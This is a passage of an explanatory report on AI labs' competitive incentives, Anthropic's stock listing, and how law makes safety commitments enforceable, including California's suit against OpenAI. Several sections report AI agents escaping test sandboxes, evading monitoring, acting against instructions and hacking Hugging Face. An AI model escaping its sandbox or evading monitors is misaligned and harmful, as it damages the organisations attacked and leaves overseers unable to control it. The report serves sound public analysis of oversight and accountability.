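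These cases suggest that competition doesn't always make labs cut corners. In most of them, the lab had already seen an accident or could demonstrate a specific danger, and the known delays lasted weeks. They don't show what a lab would do if the evidence were ambiguous and waiting meant losing its largest customers. Both companies' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account, and the contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix on the subject.

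### How candour can cost a lab

Competition also affects what labs disclose. Suppose, for illustration, that two labs have equally dangerous models and each safety test has a 20% chance of finding something alarming. A lab that runs ten independent tests has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of at least one alarming result, compared with 36% for a lab that runs two. If both publish everything they find, the more careful lab will probably look more dangerous, so a count of reported incidents is a poor way to rank companies.

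The UK's AI Security Institute has reported 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cybersecurity tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5. The findings are useful, but a company that never gave the institute a model could not have appeared in them. OpenAI faces a similar problem after reviewing its agents' past activity. It told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving those agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Each of those organisations now knows it may have a complaint against OpenAI, whereas a company that hadn't checked would have had nobody to notify.

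Anthropic used more than 90 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News reported the length of this section in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, used about 38 pages in its own prospectus, even though it also had to cover the risks of its rocket business.

Warnings can also help people who sue. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophe. It is easier to argue that a company knew about a danger if it has published the danger in detail. But nothing suggests that Anthropic's frankness caused the lawsuit, which also names companies that publish much less.

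Candour sometimes benefits a lab. When OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement, thezvi gave it "kudos", though he responded to the model's improved evasion of monitoring with "holy hell". Anthropic's warnings about AI also helped it stand out as the careful lab and attract staff such as Coxon. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk carried little risk for Anthropic until it had to put the same warnings in a prospectus, where they carry legal liability.

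That liability partly reverses the usual incentive, since investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them. Companies may respond with long lists of dangers that aren't very informative. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem. Both this complaint and the headlines are reasonable. Anthropic listed an unusual number of dangers, but investors can't judge from a long list how likely the worst ones are.

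### Revenue and the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but has postponed it until next year. As a result, far more is public about Anthropic's finances than about OpenAI's. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives the latest quarterly figure, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the highest total for computing contracts.

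| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier | Confirmed in its filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | About $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter | Confirmed by the company |
| Anthropic's contracts for computing power | At least $417 billion, or up to nearly $900 billion with conditional deals | Reported, from journalists' counts |
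| OpenAI's valuation in its current funding round | $1.25 trillion | Reported by Bloomberg |

The computing contracts probably put more pressure on Anthropic than any shareholder does. Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity even if it goes unused. During a pause in training, it could use some of the chips to serve customers, but without new models it might not have enough demand to use them fully. The firm commitments alone equal nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly.

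Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. They also report that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several months, and outside shareholders could not vote to stop it. The founders would still lose money if the share price fell, because their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

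Enforcing safety rules can also directly reduce a lab's revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. It keeps earning from these accounts while it investigates them, so slow investigations are profitable. There is no evidence that Anthropic delays investigations for this reason. It expects the share of revenue from these customers to fall as enforcement improves.

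Despite its warnings about AI's risks, Anthropic sold shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they opened at $111.50. Some investors care about safety for business reasons. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). An investor who thinks this way might support a short delay that prevents an expensive accident, but would have little reason to support one that only protects people outside the company.

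News outlets gave two explanations for OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing, and both could be true. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sam Altman had signalled a delay because of growing safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Waiting also carries a risk, since some analysts thought investors might not have the appetite for two huge AI listings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

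On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow frontier AI development unilaterally, and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed in using AI to build better AI.

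## Can a lab be held to what it publishes?

It would be hard to sue over Amodei's promise to wait until Anthropic is confident in its systems, because the company decides when it is confident. Other published claims, such as test scores, are much easier to prove false.

### Reports, intentions and undertakings

The sentences in system cards and safety frameworks fall into three kinds.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it false or broken | Who could act |
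|---|---|---|---|
| Report of what the lab did or found | OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra: the model refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks | OpenAI's records show a different rate, or it ran the test differently from its description | Consumer regulators and state attorneys general; investors, if it affected the price they paid |
| Statement of intention | Anthropic's longer-term safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" | Anthropic did not really have these goals when it published them | The same people, but they would need evidence of what the company was planning |
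| Undertaking | OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards | OpenAI carries on without specifying them | California's attorney general, if the promise is part of the framework that state law requires the lab to follow |

An accurate report can still mislead, as the 91.5% figure would have if OpenAI had not explained that the prompts targeted older models. Many reports also describe a continuing practice, such as monitoring, and the description may become false after publication if the practice stops.

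A lab that states an intention and later changes its mind has not lied. A promise is stronger, but a promise on a company's website is usually not a contract with the public, because readers give nothing in return for it.

### How wording weakens a promise

Suppose a lab writes, "We will give an outside evaluator the final model for at least 14 days before every release." Anyone who knew the dates could tell whether the lab had kept its word. Suppose instead it writes, "We intend to give outside evaluators appropriate access, which may include unreleased models." The lab could give one evaluator an hour with an old model without breaking that promise. "Intend" describes only a plan, "appropriate" leaves the amount of access to the lab, and "may" allows it to withhold unreleased models.

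Real documents contain similar wording. OpenAI's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so it could send the group none of them. Its safeguards for a Critical model must "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. That requirement still limits OpenAI somewhat, because it would be making a false statement if it called safeguards sufficient while its decision-makers believed otherwise, though proving this would take internal emails or a witness.

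Labs have a good reason to leave some room for judgement in what they promise. A lab that promised in 2024 to run a particular biology test on every model might now be running a test that every model passes. It could avoid the problem by promising a fixed minimum and leaving the choice of additional tests open.

A lab's right to amend its policy limits even its precise commitments. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. But an amendment changes only what the lab owes from then on. If a lab breaks its policy in March and rewrites it in April, any claim it made in March to be following the policy was still false.

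A lab is less free to change a promise when the other party must agree to the change. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico story, reports that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with Bonta when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement required OpenAI to make security commitments, including having an internal committee review each model's safety and security.

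### The law against deception

In the United States, general consumer law applies to false safety claims even when no law required the company to make them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the commission's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission normally presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. A lab would therefore struggle to defend a false safety claim by arguing that few customers read system cards.

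Privacy policies are a useful precedent because the FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deception even when the company did not have to make them. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over such promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The case also shows a weakness of Section 5, under which the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it.

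Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so outsiders can only file complaints with it. The privacy group EPIC filed one, *In re OpenAI* (2024), accusing OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC can also demand information from companies. It did so in 2025 over the safety of AI chatbot companions, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).

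States have their own consumer laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to. The attorney general can sue without finding a customer who lost money, but a private person must have lost money or property to sue.

A 2002 case against Nike is probably the closest precedent for a suit over a safety document. Nike had publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and a Californian sued, claiming the statements were false. Nike argued that the Constitution protected its statements as part of a public debate. California's Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers, and let the case continue. Nike later settled, so no court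 decided whether the statements were true. A lab that describes its own testing to customers would have trouble distinguishing its case from Nike's, though it could argue that parts of a system card are scientific research.

Other states are using general law against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general sued the company in June 2026 under the state's deceptive trade practices law and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. That suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and was filed before the attack on Hugging Face. In August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack and warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

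### California's suit against OpenAI

California was the first state to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, with one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta attacks what OpenAI told the public about its testing. According to the state, OpenAI gave assurances that:

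- it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight
- it monitored its models robustly
- it tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from escaping and doing damage.

Bonta calls these assurances misleading. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections when it trained and experimented with models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

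Most of the disputed statements describe a continuing practice, so they are easier to check than promises about the future. OpenAI's records should show who or what was watching the agents, and when. "Constant" monitoring is also a hard standard to meet. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The deception claim therefore looks plausible, though much depends on OpenAI's exact words, when it used them and which tests it was describing.

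OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says it still lacks details of most of the cases. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

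The public-nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having published anything false. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something a community shares, such as clean water or safe streets. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such tests. If the court agrees, it could order OpenAI to change its testing.

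Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance verdict against companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law was unsuited to regulating products. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed particular organisations, which can sue for themselves, and that the wider danger has not materialised. The number of incidents helps the state answer that argument, if the state can show that they affected enough people.

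Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI adopt safer testing, return any money it gained through unfair competition, and give up the resulting profits. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. If the court counted eighty incidents against each of two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted a million misleading messages to Californians, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for a single defendant. There is precedent for counting messages, as a California appeals court in 2022 upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based largely on the number of communications.

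Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, objected that the state was targeting one company over a problem that all the major labs have found. He said OpenAI had worked on it extensively and openly since the attack. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists the steps he cited, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions.

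The first part of this reply is stronger against the nuisance claim than the deception claim. If every careful lab has the same trouble, OpenAI's testing may have been as reasonable as theirs. But a rival's similar accident wouldn't make OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring true. The improvements since July may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they don't change what OpenAI told the public before the attack.

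OpenAI's complaint about incentives is fairer, because the state relied partly on the company's own disclosures. A court could avoid discouraging such disclosures by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty.

### What investors can claim

Investors can also sue over false safety statements. Under US securities law, people who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering could sue over a material false statement in its prospectus, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For a false statement in a system card, they would have to prove that Anthropic knew the statement was false or was reckless, and that the statement caused their loss. OpenAI is not yet listed, but its private investors could bring a similar claim.

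Investors have difficulty suing over vague promises. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded shareholders when its chief executive violated its published code of ethics, because such codes express aspirations. The same court was stricter in 2023 with Facebook, which had told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew they already had. A lab that warned that its agents "could" escape after some had already done so would risk a similar lawsuit.

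### Laws that turn the documents into duties

Consumer and securities law punish companies for misleading people but do not generally require them to publish a safety framework. California chose to require one after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* explains that SB 1047 would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Newsom instead asked a group of experts for advice, and their report became the basis of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He signed it on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

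SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes those duties as writing and implementing protocols for catastrophic risk, publishing transparency reports and reporting regularly to the state. A lab's system card can serve as its transparency report if it contains the required information, including a summary of the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

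| Law | What the lab must publish | Must it follow its own framework? | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Yes | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
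| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | A public summary of training data; under the Code, also summaries of the safety framework and model reports where needed to deal with serious risks | Yes, for companies that sign the Code; the Act also requires every developer of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office |

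California's law makes the biggest change to the legal status of a lab's published commitments. Before 2026, anyone who wanted to take legal action against a lab for breaking its safety framework had to show that the framework had deceived people. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty simply because a large lab did not follow its framework. The lab can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

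SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a lab is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects certain safety employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations. These protections matter because outsiders rarely have the records needed to prove that a lab broke its commitments.

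The front page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on violations of SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, including those that violate other laws. But the general laws fit the facts better in some ways. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and the known harm to Hugging Face was far smaller. To use SB 53, California would have to argue that OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring were part of how it managed those much larger risks.

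New York revised its law before it took effect and brought it close to California's. But New York gives labs 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers.

Illinois's SB 315 would require annual outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. The state's House passed the bill 110 to 0 on 29 May 2026, and the governor confirmed that he would sign it, according to a timeline by Tech Jacks Solutions. An auditor can look at records that a lab never publishes, so Illinois could learn of a broken promise without waiting for an accident or a whistleblower.

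The European system gives the regulator more control over the standard. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in another way. Signatories send the AI Office their frameworks and a safety report on each model. A lab that follows its own framework can still break the law if the framework is too weak to meet the Act's requirements.

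European fines can also be much larger. Three per cent of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. At that rate of revenue, Anthropic earns $1 million, the Californian maximum for one violation, in about 12 minutes. American penalties can add up over many violations, and a lab found to have broken its word could lose customers. But a $1 million fine is a very small direct financial threat to the largest labs. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so the European threat is largely untested.

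### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without protections the company had promised. OpenAI had treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework linked that level to protections against a model that acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work.

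OpenAI disagreed about what its own document required. It wrote in the model's system card that these protections were needed only when a model was both rated High in cybersecurity and able to work autonomously over long periods. It did not think it had firm evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. According to a correction that Fortune (2026) added to Nolan's (2026) article, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI meant the system card passage to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law. The state's justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

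The Midas Project was right to raise the question. A company invites suspicion when it explains a rule in the same document that reports its compliance, even if the explanation is honest. OpenAI could have published the clarification beforehand as an amendment, with its reasons. But if the framework was truly ambiguous, a violation would be hard to prove, and the allegation remains unproven.

SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's claim that it was complying, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. Nobody has yet established whether judges should interpret an unclear framework in favour of the lab that wrote it, which would give labs little reason to write clearly.

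### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Critics can object that a law like SB 53 lets each lab write the standard by which the state will judge it. A lab that promises 14 days of outside testing before every release breaks the law if it gives testers only 12, while a lab that promises "appropriate" testing could give them two days, call that appropriate and probably comply. Lawyers would therefore advise the first lab to make its promise vaguer.

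A lab can also split its promises between documents. It might put a few modest duties in the framework it designates for regulators and leave its more ambitious promises in blog posts, which SB 53 wouldn't require it to follow. Deception law would still cover the blog posts, but the state would again have to prove that they had misled someone.

SB 53 limits vagueness a little by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. But each lab largely decides how strict to be on each subject. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was possible only because OpenAI's framework was specific enough for an outsider to claim that the company had violated it.

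Defenders of these laws can reply that once every large lab has to publish a framework, legislators can see which promises are common and practical, then make them compulsory. If most labs already give testers 14 days, for instance, a law requiring 14 days would be hard to dismiss as unworkable. Regulators can also compare a lab's new wording with the old and ask why it removed a number. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to some of the law's definitions each year, although the legislature would have to adopt them. Reuters reported that some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models.

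This is a good argument for passing a disclosure law when legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed technical rules, and such a law may have been the strongest California could get after the veto of SB 1047. The argument is weaker as a defence of leaving the law unchanged, because legislators have to tighten it and the labs can lobby against that. Audits alone won't solve the problem either. When Illinois's auditors start work in 2028, they will be able to check whether a lab that promised its testers 14 days gave them that long. If the lab promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditors will need someone else's standard to judge whether two days was enough.
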